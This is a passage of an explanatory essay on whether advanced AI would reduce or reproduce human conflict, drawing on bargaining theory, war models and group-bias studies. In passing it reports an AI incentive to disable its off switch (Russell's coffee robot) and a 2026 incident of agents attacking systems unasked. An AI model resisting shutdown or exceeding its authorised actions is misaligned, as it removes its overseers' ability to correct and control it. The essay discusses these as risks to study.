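# Would advanced AI reduce human conflict or reproduce it?

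## What the question means

Economists, philosophers and the heads of AI companies have written about whether advanced AI would reduce human conflict or reproduce it. Some expect AI to make agreements easy to find. Others expect it to reproduce the conflicts of the people who build and own it. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "conflict", which covers both people wanting incompatible things and the harm they do to one another as a result.

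### A dispute between neighbours

Sebastian Galiani's *AI at Your Side* works through a numerical version of a dispute made famous by the economist Ronald Coase, in which a rancher's steers wander onto the farm next door and trample the crop. Left to himself, the rancher keeps five steers. A herd of three would leave the two neighbours $150 better off between them, because the crop saved is worth more than the beef given up. If talking is free, they settle on three whether or not the rancher is legally liable for the damage. Liability affects only who pays whom. A liable rancher compensates the farmer; otherwise, the farmer pays him to thin the herd.

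Galiani then supposes that reaching a deal costs $200. A liable rancher still has reason to cut the herd to three, because he owes for the trampled crop whether or not he and the farmer make a deal. Without liability, only a deal could shrink the herd, and it would cost more than the $150 it would gain. The rancher therefore keeps all five steers, and the farmer bears the damage.

In all of these outcomes the neighbours have a *clash of aims*, a situation in which two parties cannot both have all they want, whether or not they fight over it. The farmer would like no cattle in his field and no bill, and the rancher would like five steers and no bill. Suppose the farmer shoots a steer, the rancher pulls down a fence in return, and each hires a lawyer. A year later a judge orders roughly what they could have agreed on the first afternoon, and between them they have lost a steer and a fence and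 paid two lawyers. This is a *costly conflict*, a fight that leaves every party worse off than some settlement they could have reached. The *bargaining range* is the set of settlements that both would have preferred to the fight, and much of the modern theory of war is about why parties fight even when such a range exists.

Communities can be in the same position. In *Unit 10 Market successes and failures*, a chapter of CORE Econ's economics textbook, banana growing harms fishermen, and paying the plantation owners to grow fewer bananas would leave both groups better off.

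Clashes of aims would end only if people wanted compatible things, or had so much of everything that the incompatibility stopped mattering. Ending costly conflict would require less, since people whose aims clash can still find a settlement and keep to it. But an absence of fighting isn't always good. If the rancher has a private army and the farmer gives way without fighting, there is no costly conflict, but the farmer has lost his crop and their aims clash as much as before.

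### Models, agents and principals

Most of the AI systems in this debate are built on *language models*. A language model is a program that learns from an enormous body of human writing to predict what text comes next. Its developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. By itself, it produces text. An *AI agent* uses a language model and tools (a web browser, a payment account, a command line) to pursue a goal that someone has set. The *principal* is the person or organization the agent acts for, as a lawyer acts for a client. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on markets with AI agents, defines AI agents in nearly the same way, as autonomous systems that "perceive, reason, and act on behalf of human principals".

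How long an AI agent can work without supervision changes from month to month. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, as able to do tasks that would take a person about four hours, with 50% reliability. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, cited this result in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*. The figure is already out of date. By September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer. The "powerful AI" in his essays would take on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks and ask questions when it needed to, like a capable employee.

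*Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers or principals intend. In *Friendly AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) splits alignment into three problems: getting a system to learn our goals, to adopt them, and to retain them as it grows more capable. Even learning them is hard, because people leave most of what they want unsaid. In Tegmark's example, a passenger who asks a self-driving car to get to the airport as fast as possible arrives "chased by helicopters and covered in vomit".

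Tegmark writes of "our" goals, but people in a dispute have conflicting goals. If one agent were perfectly aligned with the rancher and another with the farmer, the two agents would have the same quarrel as the rancher and the farmer. Stefan Torges (2021) argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that bargaining between very powerful systems could fail catastrophically, and that successfully aligning them would not be enough to deal with this risk.

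### Where AI can stand in a dispute

An AI system can help the two neighbours settle their dispute. As a mediator, it would hear both accounts, look for a herd size and a payment that each would accept, and draft the terms. As an adviser, it might only tell them what a court would probably order. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei hopes AI can do something similar for a whole country by gathering citizens' opinions and helping them find common ground. All of this depends heavily on trust, since a mediator that the farmer believes works for the rancher is of little use to either of them.

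One party can also use the system as a tool. The rancher, for example, could have it write forty legal threats in a morning. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei lists autonomous drones, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and a "virtual Bismarck" that advises a government on strategy among the instruments of state power that worry him. If only one country's military had a datacentre full of such capability, he expects something similar to "a war between humans and mice". The outcome is harder to predict when both parties have the system, because it could help them settle sooner or let them keep litigating indefinitely.

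An AI can also be a party to a conflict, with aims that clash with those of the people around it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the standard example in a 2016 Scientific American article, *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*. A robot told only to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, since it cannot fetch coffee once somebody has turned it off. It would have this incentive even without malice or a survival instinct. Amodei sees a recent example in the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which a swarm of agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and behaved, in his words, like a "fanatically devoted collective".

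A system can move from one of these positions to another. If the farmer's negotiating agent develops a goal of its own, it becomes a third party to the quarrel, and the farmer may not realize this until later.

### Three answers

Seb Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, makes a detailed case that AI will reduce conflict. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity. He starts with the cost of reaching a deal, which is where Galiani's neighbours got stuck. He sees that cost, rather than the conflict itself, as the tragedy. If every person had an agent that had learned their preferences and could bargain with millions of other agents in a moment, he argues, the cost would fall towards nothing.

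In one of his examples, the agent of a family whose child has asthma sets a price for diesel traffic on their street. A delivery truck's agent compares that price with the cost of another route, then pays or takes the detour. When a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, every agent on the way immediately drops its price. The trucking firm and the family still want different things, but neither has to sue or lobby for a ban. Others share this hope. Alex Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, foresees agents that negotiate and verify on people's behalf, and the research group Forethought thinks near-term AI could make it much easier for groups to find deals that benefit them all.

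Krier raises several objections himself. Because rich people can outbid poor ones, he would settle some questions by equal votes. A homeowner with a veto over a new building may name an absurd price, so Krier proposes a club in which each owner privately states the least he would accept and all receive a common price. He argues that an owner who inflates his figure gains no extra money and may kill the deal. But some owner's figure has to set the common price, and that owner does gain by inflating it if the deal survives. For persistent hold-outs, Krier adds a tax on the value they claim. He also grants that even with perfect coordination among agents, people with political power could not credibly promise not to exploit it. This is a *commitment problem*, the inability to make a promise that the other side can rely on once circumstances change.

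In his 2024 essay, Amodei expected AI to bring cures for most diseases, but he saw "no strong reason to believe" that it would structurally advance peace, because it can help both sides of a fight. He proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in AI so clear that its adversaries would do better to accept its terms than to compete. Under such a peace, the two sides' aims would still conflict, but fighting over them would no longer be worthwhile.

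Amodei's 2026 writing dwells more on the dangers, and the examples here do not forecast peace. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, presents cooperation mainly as an alliance of like-minded democracies behind export controls. By September he was also calling for coordination with authoritarian governments, to the extent possible. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI is capable of great good and great ill, "much like the human mind itself", and that the size of the risk depends on the people who build and govern it.

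The view that AI will inherit conflict starts from an observation by two Cambridge philosophers, Huw Price and Karina Vold, that humans are themselves "far from reliably human-friendly". People do terrible things to one another and to other creatures, they write, and a superintelligent machine that did no better would amplify the worst in them. Price and Vold single out tribalism, the ease with which people ignore the suffering of strangers. Tribalism could leave people at the mercy of "some other tribe's AI", which would merely be serving people's hostility to one another. It could also leave them unable to trust their own AI, because they had taught it that not all suffering matters.

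Price and Vold offer this as a warning, not a prediction. They think machines might become better moral guides than people are, if people can tell them what to look for despite disagreeing about their own ideals. They worry about that outcome too, because a machine that held everyone to high moral standards might take away people's freedom to favour their own tribe and leave them living in "a well-curated moral zoo". In his January essay, Amodei attributes the inheritance to training, in which models take on "a vast range of humanlike motivations" from human work. Whether those include the motives that make people fight is a separate dispute.

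Jesse Clifton argues in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that AI may change the form conflict takes. His research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies catastrophic conflict involving AI, names three abilities that AI could alter: making credible commitments, modifying oneself or creating successors, and modelling other agents. A change in the ability to make commitments could prevent conflict or make it worse. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and a driver who visibly throws out his steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if the other has just done the same, they crash.

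*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the same group, describes a similar case in which two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in demands totaling 120% before either finds out. But the same ability would let an AI commit to cooperating if and only if the other had made the identical commitment, an assurance people can seldom give one another.

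Clifton also borrows an example from the political scientist Robert Powell, in which two countries claim the same territory. If they trusted the same war simulator, they could award the territory by a random draw from it, which would give each country the same chance of winning as a battle would. Both would still want the whole territory, but they would avoid the losses of fighting for it.

More than one of these views could be right. Krier's examples are traffic, building and smoke, while Clifton is concerned with catastrophes and points out that losses from failed bargaining may grow massively with the parties' capabilities. A world with far fewer disputes between neighbours and a few far worse wars would fit both accounts, but it would look like progress if measured only by the number of disputes.

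### What each kind of evidence can show

Nobody has yet observed the most advanced systems in this debate, so all conclusions about them are inferred from indirect evidence. Theory can show what follows from its assumptions, such as that two parties would settle if each knew the other's strength and could trust the other's word, but not whether those assumptions hold. Clifton cautions that AI systems and their operators may not behave like the rational agents in the models.

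Studies of people can isolate a cause of hostility, for example by sorting strangers into groups with arbitrary labels and observing whom they favour. The results apply to AI only to the extent that AI systems share that cause. Evidence from imprisoning or otherwise isolating violent people can help estimate only how much violence comes from a few individuals and stops when the state removes them. It doesn't apply to most quarrels, in which nobody is violent by disposition.

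Experiments on AI agents are closer to the subject, and researchers can run the same dispute a thousand times with one detail changed. But a model may behave differently in tests than in use, and Amodei notes that faults can arise in training without showing up in tests or small-scale use. The results also go out of date quickly. Looking back, Amodei compares alignment work on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

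Trials of AI as a mediator involve people who really disagree, and can show whether they are closer to agreement by the end of the session. They cannot show whether an agreement lasted unless someone follows up later, and people who compromise on a matter of opinion may not do so over land. The conduct of deployed systems has real stakes and is not scripted by an experimenter. But most of what is known about it comes from reports of incidents, often from the companies that built the systems, and these reports don't record how often nothing went wrong.

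## Arguments that human conflict is permanent

### Gain, safety and reputation

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), argued that people come into conflict because they are roughly equal. Even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by plotting or joining forces with others, so everyone has some hope of getting what he wants. When two people want something they cannot both have, neither has much reason to give up, and they become enemies. Hobbes called this cause of quarrel competition.

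Distrust, which Hobbes called diffidence, makes matters worse. A man who has planted a field and built a house must expect others to band together to take them, and perhaps his life. Waiting for them is dangerous, so he is safer overpowering anyone who might become a threat, even if he has no desire for conquest. Hobbes thought that some people do enjoy conquest, and that their neighbours, who would otherwise be "glad to be at ease within modest bounds", must then expand too in order to survive.

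People also fight for reputation, or glory. They want others to value them as highly as they value themselves, and will fight over "a word, a smile, a different opinion", or a slight to their family or nation.

Hobbes thought people were at war for as long as they were known to be willing to fight and nothing assured them of peace. He compared war to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a single shower. Much of the damage comes without any fighting, because people don't farm or build when they can't count on keeping the results. Hobbes replied to readers who thought this view of human beings too dark that they locked their doors at night and their chests by day, even though their country had laws and officers to enforce them. He granted that the whole world had probably never lived this way at once.

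Hobbes thought people could stop killing each other. Fear of death and the desire for a comfortable life incline them to peace, and a "common power" strong enough to overawe everyone makes it safe to act on those feelings. Under such a power, the rancher and the farmer would still want the same field and resent an insult, but neither would need to attack first. Hobbes therefore argues that the motives for conflict are permanent, but that violence depends on whether anyone keeps order. He noted that kings, who have nobody above them, keep their weapons pointed at one another at all times.

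### Rank and rival values

Prosperity should weaken the first of Hobbes's causes, since people have less reason to fight over bread when it is plentiful. The economist Fred Hirsch argued in *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*, that this does not work for positional goods, which people value, directly or indirectly, because they are scarce. No amount of growth can satisfy everyone's desire for distinction, exclusive access or leadership. An encyclopedia entry on the positional economy gives the example that only one person can be president of a company, however much productivity rises.

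Rank is the clearest case. If somebody in an office moves up from fifth place to fourth, a colleague drops to fifth, and doubling everyone's salary doesn't change the order. Hirsch expected positional motives to matter more as they spread, so that each increase in output would do less to give people what they want. A rich society could therefore quarrel less about food and more about schools, scenic views and titles.

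Hirsch considered much of this competition wasteful. The economist John Nye, in *Economic Growth. Part II. Irreducible Inequality*, regards it as a positive force that helps spread the benefits of growth. But he agrees that nobody can mass-produce these goods, and the argument for permanence depends only on that point. People can avoid some of the competition by seeking different kinds of distinction. A chess player and a rose grower can each be the best in town, so a society with many kinds of distinction has fewer conflicts over status than one in which everybody wants the same title, although only one person can come first in each kind.

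In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that people pursue many ends that are good in themselves, that some of these ends are incompatible, and that there is no common measure for deciding how much of one to give up for another. On this view, called *value pluralism*, people can come into conflict even without scarcity or vanity. Suppose a town is deciding whether parents may take their children out of school to raise them in a strict religious community. Residents have to weigh the parents' liberty against the children's chance of a different life, and two who agree on every fact and wish everybody well could still vote differently.

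If Berlin was right, people's aims would sometimes clash even if nobody were poor, selfish or mistaken, but those clashes need not lead to fights. Berlin thought societies should accept untidy compromises and leave people room to choose, because no arrangement could realise every value in full. He reserved his harsher warnings for people who believed they had found such an arrangement and were willing to sacrifice others to reach it.

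### Overconfidence and loyalty

Hobbes remarked that almost all men think themselves wiser than almost everyone else. Johnson and Fowler (2009), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, built a model to explain how such a mistake could survive natural selection. Two individuals find a resource, and each claims it if he thinks he is stronger than the other. Each judges his rival's strength with some error, and an overconfident individual also overestimates his own. If only one claims the resource, he gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, both are harmed, and the stronger one gets the resource.

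Suppose the resource is worth 3 and each side loses 1 by fighting over it. Winning a fight then brings a net gain of 2, losing one brings −1, and taking an unclaimed resource brings 3. An overconfident individual loses some fights he should have avoided, but he also takes resources that stronger, more cautious rivals leave unclaimed, and he never avoids a fight he would have won. Because the loss from fighting is small relative to the value of the resource, his gains outweigh his losses. In the simplest version of the model, where every misjudgement of a rival is the same size, overconfidence takes over the population whenever the resource is worth more than one and a half times what each side loses by fighting.

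When the errors follow a bell curve, the threshold ratio of prize to cost falls to about 0.7, so overconfidence can spread even where a fight costs somewhat more than the prize is worth. Below the threshold, underconfidence spreads instead. Accurate self-assessment is stable only at one exact ratio. The bias also grows with uncertainty about the rival, so Johnson and Fowler expected it most in dealings with foreign powers, new technologies and untested leaders.

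The individuals in this model can claim a resource or leave it, but they cannot offer to split it. The model is therefore a better explanation of why people overrate themselves than of why they fail to settle. It also doesn't make overconfidence a fixed feature of human beings, because the result depends on how damaging fights are. Johnson and Fowler suggest that the bias may have been useful in our evolutionary past and may do harm now that some fights, including wars, have become more damaging relative to the prize. They add that people can acquire the bias by imitation and learning, in which case people could presumably lose it the same way.

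Group loyalty raises a different evolutionary puzzle, since a person who dies for his neighbours leaves fewer children than one who stays at home. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, simulated bands of foragers in which each person was either altruistic or not, and either tolerant of outsiders or hostile to them ("parochial"). Both altruism and hostility were handicaps within any one group. Altruists gave up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02 that their whole group shared, so they did worse than companions who took the benefit and contributed nothing. Hostile people missed the gains from peaceful dealings with other groups.

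War changed the result. Only people who were both altruistic and hostile fought, because hostile people who were not altruists would not risk death for the others. The group with more fighters tended to win, and its children settled the land of those killed. Evenly matched groups avoided war, so most wars were between a group with many fighters and one with few. A fighter's sacrifice therefore mostly helped other fighters, and altruism and hostility could spread together even though neither would have survived alone.

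The simulated world had 20 groups of 26 adults, and a quarter of each generation moved to another group. Over many thousands of generations, it was either peaceful or warlike most of the time. In the peaceful state, about 4% of people were hostile altruists and 24% of meetings between groups were hostile. In the warlike state, two-thirds of people were hostile altruists and three-quarters of meetings were hostile. War in the warlike state killed 3.6% of the population per generation, less than a third of the rate that Choi and Bowles take from archaeological and ethnographic evidence, so the result doesn't depend on an implausibly high death rate.

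In the simulation's peaceful condition, most people were tolerant but not altruistic. If humans did evolve as the model describes, their willingness to sacrifice for one another and their hostility to strangers have a common origin, and it might be hard to keep one without the other. But Choi and Bowles say that nobody has found genes for these traits, and that they have shown only how such a predisposition could have evolved, if it exists. They also cite ample evidence that teaching and experience can redirect or override hostility to outsiders. Even in the simulation, the population occasionally moved between the two conditions, so neither was permanent. Laboratory studies of group bias, discussed later, are a better guide to how strong the tendency is in living people.

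### Why fight instead of settling?

Rank, rival values, overconfidence and loyalty can all explain why two parties are at odds, but they don't explain why the parties would accept the losses of a fight when they could divide the prize without one. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) made this the central question about war and complained that most of the standard explanations never address it. For instance, countries can fight because no world government exists to stop them, but that doesn't explain why they would choose to when fighting harms both sides.

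His model takes two countries, A and B, that dispute a prize worth 1. Suppose A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would bring losses of 0.1 to A and 0.15 to B, in the same units as the prize. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25 to B. A will therefore accept any share above 0.5, and B will accept any share above 0.25, which leaves less than 0.75 for A. Any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.75 is better than war for both countries.

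In general, if A wins with probability *p* and the costs are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, the bargaining range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Its width is the sum of the two costs, because the parties can divide what the war would have destroyed. The range exists even though every gain for A is an equal loss for B, so a permanent clash of aims is not enough to make rational parties fight.

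The result assumes that there is a true probability of victory, that the prize can be divided, and that leaders do not prefer a gamble for the whole prize to a safe share of the same average value. Fearon thinks few leaders have had this preference, with Hitler as a possible exception.

Fearon also treats each country as a single decision-maker, which leaves out leaders who benefit from a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. A leader of A who lost nothing by fighting would accept no less than 0.6, and a deal would still be possible. One who personally gained 0.2 from the war, perhaps by silencing his opponents at home, would demand 0.8, and B would rather fight than agree. Fearon set such cases aside to study rational states, but he considered them very important in practice.

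Misjudgement can also eliminate the range of deals that both sides prefer to war. Suppose that A still expects to win with probability 0.6, but B overrates its army and puts its own chance at 0.7. After subtracting their war costs of 0.1 and 0.15, A wants at least 0.5 and B now wants at least 0.55, which together exceed the whole of what they are dividing. With these costs, no deal is possible once the two sides' combined overoptimism exceeds 0.25. Fearon also asked whether two countries could fight even if neither reasoned badly, and he found two main ways they could.

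### Private information

*Private information* is what one party knows about its own strength or resolve that the other cannot check. Suppose that A is either strong, with a 0.8 chance of winning, or weak, with a 0.4 chance, and only A knows which. B makes one offer, and A either accepts it or fights. A loses 0.1 by fighting and B loses 0.15, as before, so a strong A accepts 0.7 or more and a weak A accepts 0.3 or more.

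If B offers 0.7, A accepts whether it is strong or weak, and B keeps 0.3. If B offers 0.3, a weak A accepts and B keeps 0.7, but a strong A fights, and B can expect only 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05. Let *q* be B's estimate of the probability that A is weak. The low offer is then worth 0.7*q* + 0.05(1 − *q*) to B, which is more than 0.3 whenever *q* is above about 0.38. So even if B thinks A is probably strong, with a 60% chance for example, its best choice is still to offer 0.3, which leads to a fight whenever A is strong.

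B made no error in accepting a known risk of war for the chance of a better bargain, just as a house buyer can sensibly make a low offer knowing that the seller may refuse. When A turns out to be strong, the two sides fight, although both would have preferred any settlement that gave A a share between 0.7 and 0.95.

A strong A cannot avoid the war just by announcing its strength. A weak A would make the same announcement, since being believed would raise its share from 0.3 to 0.7, so B learns nothing from it. To persuade B, a strong A must do something that a weak A would find too expensive or too dangerous. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, and making public promises that a leader would suffer for breaking. Some of these actions also increase the danger of war.

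In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning made little difference in Berlin, where the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Russia would have had reason to give the same warning if it had been bluffing.

Ten years earlier, Russia's leaders had been almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. Telling the Russians this would not have helped, because they had no reason to believe it and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

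### Promises that cannot bind

Two countries that know everything about each other may still fight if one is gaining strength. Suppose A and B must divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. A's chance of winning a war is 0.2 this year and 0.8 next year. Each side loses 0.1 if they fight, and the winner of a war this year keeps both prizes.

If B fights now, it wins both prizes with probability 0.8 and expects 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole prize this year, worth 1. Next year A could fight and expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so A will not settle for less, which leaves B at most 0.3. B therefore attacks, because peace is worth at most 1.3 to it.

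Yet some deals would be better for both than war. War now would be worth only 0.3 to A, so a promise to give B all of this year's prize and 0.6 of next year's would leave A with 0.4 and B with 1.6. But next year, A would be entitled to only 0.4 under the deal and could expect 0.7 by fighting. B can foresee this, so it has no reason to accept the promise. This is the *commitment problem* that Krier raised about political power.

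If power shifted more slowly, so that A's chance of winning rose only from 0.2 to 0.5, A could credibly leave B as much as 0.6 next year. Peace could then be worth up to 1.6 to B, and B would no longer gain by attacking. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) shows that large, rapid shifts of power cause the same breakdown in models of coups, long civil wars and wars between states. Fearon points out that the declining side fears the terms it will have to accept once its rival is strong, even if it does not fear an attack. In 1914 the leaders of Germany and Austria expected a stronger Russia to press harder in the Balkans, and no Russian promise of restraint would have bound a later Russian government.

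The thing in dispute can itself be a source of power. In 1939, Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. Losing the islands may have been less harmful to Finland than a war would be, but the Finns doubted that he would stop there. They refused, partly because the islands would put him in a better position to demand more, and the Winter War followed.

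The same theory also covers Hobbes's diffidence. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. A and B in the original example can face the same problem. If A would win with probability 0.8 by striking first but only 0.4 if B struck first, A would need a share above 0.7 to refrain from attacking, while B would refrain only if A's share were below 0.55, so no division would satisfy both. Fearon doubts that this problem alone has started many wars, since the powers of 1914 had lived at peace with the same weapons until that July. He thinks the advantage of striking first more likely narrows the range of settlements both sides would accept, which makes other problems harder to solve.

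### Prizes that cannot be split

Some disputes seem to allow no middle ground. Only one prince can be king of Spain, and Fearon mentions abortion as a possible case in domestic politics. If one side must get everything and the other nothing, there may be no settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon accepted this logic but doubted that it explained many wars, because parties can usually add money or concessions on other matters. The United States, for example, bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Parties can also draw lots, as Mafia families have done for construction contracts.

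Powell goes further and argues that an indivisible prize is really another commitment problem. A and B could use a random draw to decide who gets the crown, like the draw for disputed territory that Clifton borrows from Powell. If A had a 0.6 chance of winning, the draw would be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, compared with 0.5 and 0.25 from a war. But if A lost the draw, it would have nothing, while a war would still be worth 0.5, so it would be tempted to fight. The parties can easily find a fair lottery, but they have no way to make the loser respect the result.

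This reasoning assumes that people would accept a lottery in principle, but some would consider it an insult to draw lots for a holy place or for a right they believe God or nature gave them. Powell cites research by Ron Hassner on how people come to see sacred sites as indivisible, and by Stacie Goddard on how leaders' arguments for a claim can make a territory seem indivisible. Berlin's rival values are likely to cause the same problem, because a price that would satisfy someone who wants land may offend someone who believes he is defending justice.

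### What abundance and better information could remove

Abundance could remove fights over goods that people can produce in quantity, such as food and medicine. It could also make other disputes easier to settle, because the costs of war in Fearon's model are relative to the value of the prize. If A and B came to care half as much about the territory while a war remained just as destructive, their relative costs would double to 0.2 and 0.3, and the bargaining range would widen from 0.5–0.75 to 0.4–0.9. But growth can also make a contested thing more valuable, as oil did for some deserts, and in Johnson and Fowler's model, larger prizes lead to more conflict. Abundance also would not allow two rivals to both hold first place, or reconcile the residents who disagree about the town's schools.

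Better information would prevent a war that starts because one state underestimates a strong rival. It might also correct overconfidence, but only in people who are willing to change their minds. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders concluded from a rival's firmness in a crisis that their own chances in a war were worse than they had thought. Rational leaders would draw that conclusion, so he suspected that poor reasoning might be a more important cause of disagreements about strength than military secrets are.

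Powell doubts that ignorance explains the longest and worst wars. In many civil wars, the two sides know each other's strength and resolve well after a few years but keep fighting. Before the Second World War, Britain made concessions while it was unsure what Hitler wanted. As his aims became clearer, it grew less willing to satisfy them, and a few days before the war Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating him. A government that learns more about its opponent may find that no acceptable settlement would last.

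More information would not have helped in the two-year example either, because A and B already knew every number. They needed either someone to hold A to its promise, as a court can hold the rancher to a contract with the farmer, or a slower change in their relative strength. Fearon notes that a rising country may even gain by giving up some of its new power, and that European states sometimes let their rivals take territory as compensation for this reason. Whether AI could enforce such promises, or would shift power faster than any bargain could keep up with, is a question for the arguments about AI itself.

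Even where all these problems persist, they don't always lead to war. Fearon concedes that secrets and the lack of a world government are always present in international politics, so they cannot by themselves explain why one crisis ends in war and another doesn't. The political scientist Erik Gartzke replied in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether war breaks out in a particular case is partly a matter of chance. If he is right, wars could become rare even if their causes are permanent, because the odds of war in each crisis can fall without reaching zero.

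## What studies of people show

Choi and Bowles simulated how hostility to outsiders could have evolved, and psychologists have tested how readily people take sides. Historical counts of killings and wars give some idea of how often such divisions become violent.

### Favouring a group with no history

*Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (Tajfel, Billig and colleagues, 1971) describes experiments on how little it takes for people to favour their own side. The participants were boys aged 14 and 15. In one experiment, 64 boys guessed how many dots had flashed on a screen, and the experimenters privately told each boy which group his guesses put him in. In another, 48 boys said which paintings they preferred and were told that they belonged with the admirers of either Klee or Kandinsky. The experimenters had actually assigned the groups at random. Psychologists call a group formed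 by an arbitrary label like this a *minimal group*. The boys did not know who else was in their group, and they could gain nothing for themselves from the next task.

Each boy then divided money between two others, knowing only their code numbers and groups, by choosing one column from a printed table, or matrix. In one matrix, the first column gave 7 points to a boy in his own group and 1 to a boy in the other group. The middle column gave each of them 13. The last column was the best for both, giving 19 to the boy in his own group and 25 to the other boy. A boy who chose the first column gave the member of his own group 12 fewer points than the last column would have, in order to put him 6 points ahead of the outsider.

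Most choices were compromises, and many boys gave some weight to fairness, but overall they favoured their own group. They tended to choose columns that put it ahead even when this left its members with less money. Psychologists call this *in-group favouritism*, treating members of one's own group better than outsiders only because they belong to it. This also resembles the competition for rank that Hirsch described, because the boys gave up money for a better relative position.

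By the mid-1980s, researchers had found the same favouritism in more than 20 variants of the experiment. Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu combined 212 results on cooperation, from artificial and real groups, in *Ingroup Favoritism in Cooperation* (2014). On average, people treated insiders better than outsiders by 0.32 standard deviations. With that difference, a randomly chosen insider would get better treatment than a randomly chosen outsider about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

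The bias was only 0.19 when one person decided what another would get, but 0.42 when each person's result depended on what the other did. So some of what looks like loyalty may be an expectation that insiders will return a favour. Balliet and his colleagues also found that people were mainly helping insiders rather than trying to hurt outsiders. Tajfel's boys would give a stranger less, but the experiment does not show that they would have attacked him.

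### Robbers Cave

*Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* describes a 1954 experiment in which Muzafer Sherif and colleagues gave two groups something to fight over. They brought 22 boys aged 11 and 12, all strangers to one another, to a summer camp at Robbers Cave in Oklahoma. The boys arrived in two groups, spent about a week apart, and in that time named themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles. The staff then announced a tournament with prizes for the winning side only. The two groups traded insults, burned each other's flags and raided each other's cabins. When the researchers asked the boys to name their friends in the camp, only about 6% of the Rattlers' choices and 8% of the Eagles' were from the other group.

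Bringing the groups together for meals and films did not help, and at some meals the boys threw food. The staff then arranged problems that neither group could solve alone, such as a blocked water supply and a truck that would not start. After several days of this work, 36% of the Rattlers' choices of friends and 23% of the Eagles' were from the other group, and the boys chose to go home on the same bus.

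Sherif concluded that groups become hostile when they compete for something only one of them can have, and become friendlier when they need each other. However, the study had only one pair of groups and no comparison camp where the boys were left alone. The researchers, who were also the camp's staff, adjusted scores to keep the tournament close and let much of the raiding go ahead, stepping in mainly to prevent injuries.

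*The Lost Boys* (2018), by the psychologist Gina Perry, uses Sherif's archives and interviews with former campers to describe an earlier attempt that failed. At a camp in New York State in 1953, the boys made friends before the staff split them into two teams. The staff then took clothes and damaged belongings, hoping that each team would blame the other. Instead, the boys began to suspect the staff, and Sherif ended the study. The boys' earlier friendships may explain why competition and provocation didn't turn them against each other, but the two camps differed in other ways too.

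### Does contact reduce hostility?

The psychologist Gordon Allport proposed in 1954 that contact between groups reduces prejudice if they meet as equals and pursue common goals, especially with the support of law or custom. The best-known test of this idea, *A meta-analytic test of intergroup contact theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006), combined the results of 515 studies covering about a quarter of a million people in 38 countries. In 94% of the studies, people who had more contact with another group tended to be less prejudiced against it.

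The average correlation between contact and prejudice was −0.21, so differences in contact accounted for about 4% of the variation in prejudice. The correlation could also arise because tolerant people seek out more contact, but Pettigrew and Tropp checked for this and concluded that it did not explain their result. The more rigorous experiments gave a stronger correlation of −0.33. But *Has intergroup contact delivered* (Lowe, 2024) points out that most of the underlying studies were poorly designed for separating cause from effect.

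Paluck, Green and Green, in *The contact hypothesis re-evaluated*, counted only studies that assigned people to contact at random and measured the results after a delay. They found 27, only about ten of which had been published by the time of Pettigrew and Tropp's 2006 review. These 27 studies also suggested that contact usually reduces prejudice. But in a draft that the statistician Gelman (2017) quoted in *The Other Side of the Night*, Paluck and her co-authors reported "substantially weaker effects" for ethnic and racial prejudice, the kind most often involved in serious violence. Most of the studies involved children and students, according to Tufts University's *Intergroup contact*.

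In 2021, Paluck and three colleagues reviewed 418 experiments on reducing prejudice, including many that did not involve contact between groups. According to the podcast notes for *Can contact between groups reduce prejudice?*, they found signs that journals were publishing successes more readily than failures. Most of the experiments tested brief, small-scale programmes. Contact probably makes people somewhat less prejudiced, but these studies mainly measured attitudes, and people who come to like each other can still have disputes over property.

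### Eight centuries of homicide

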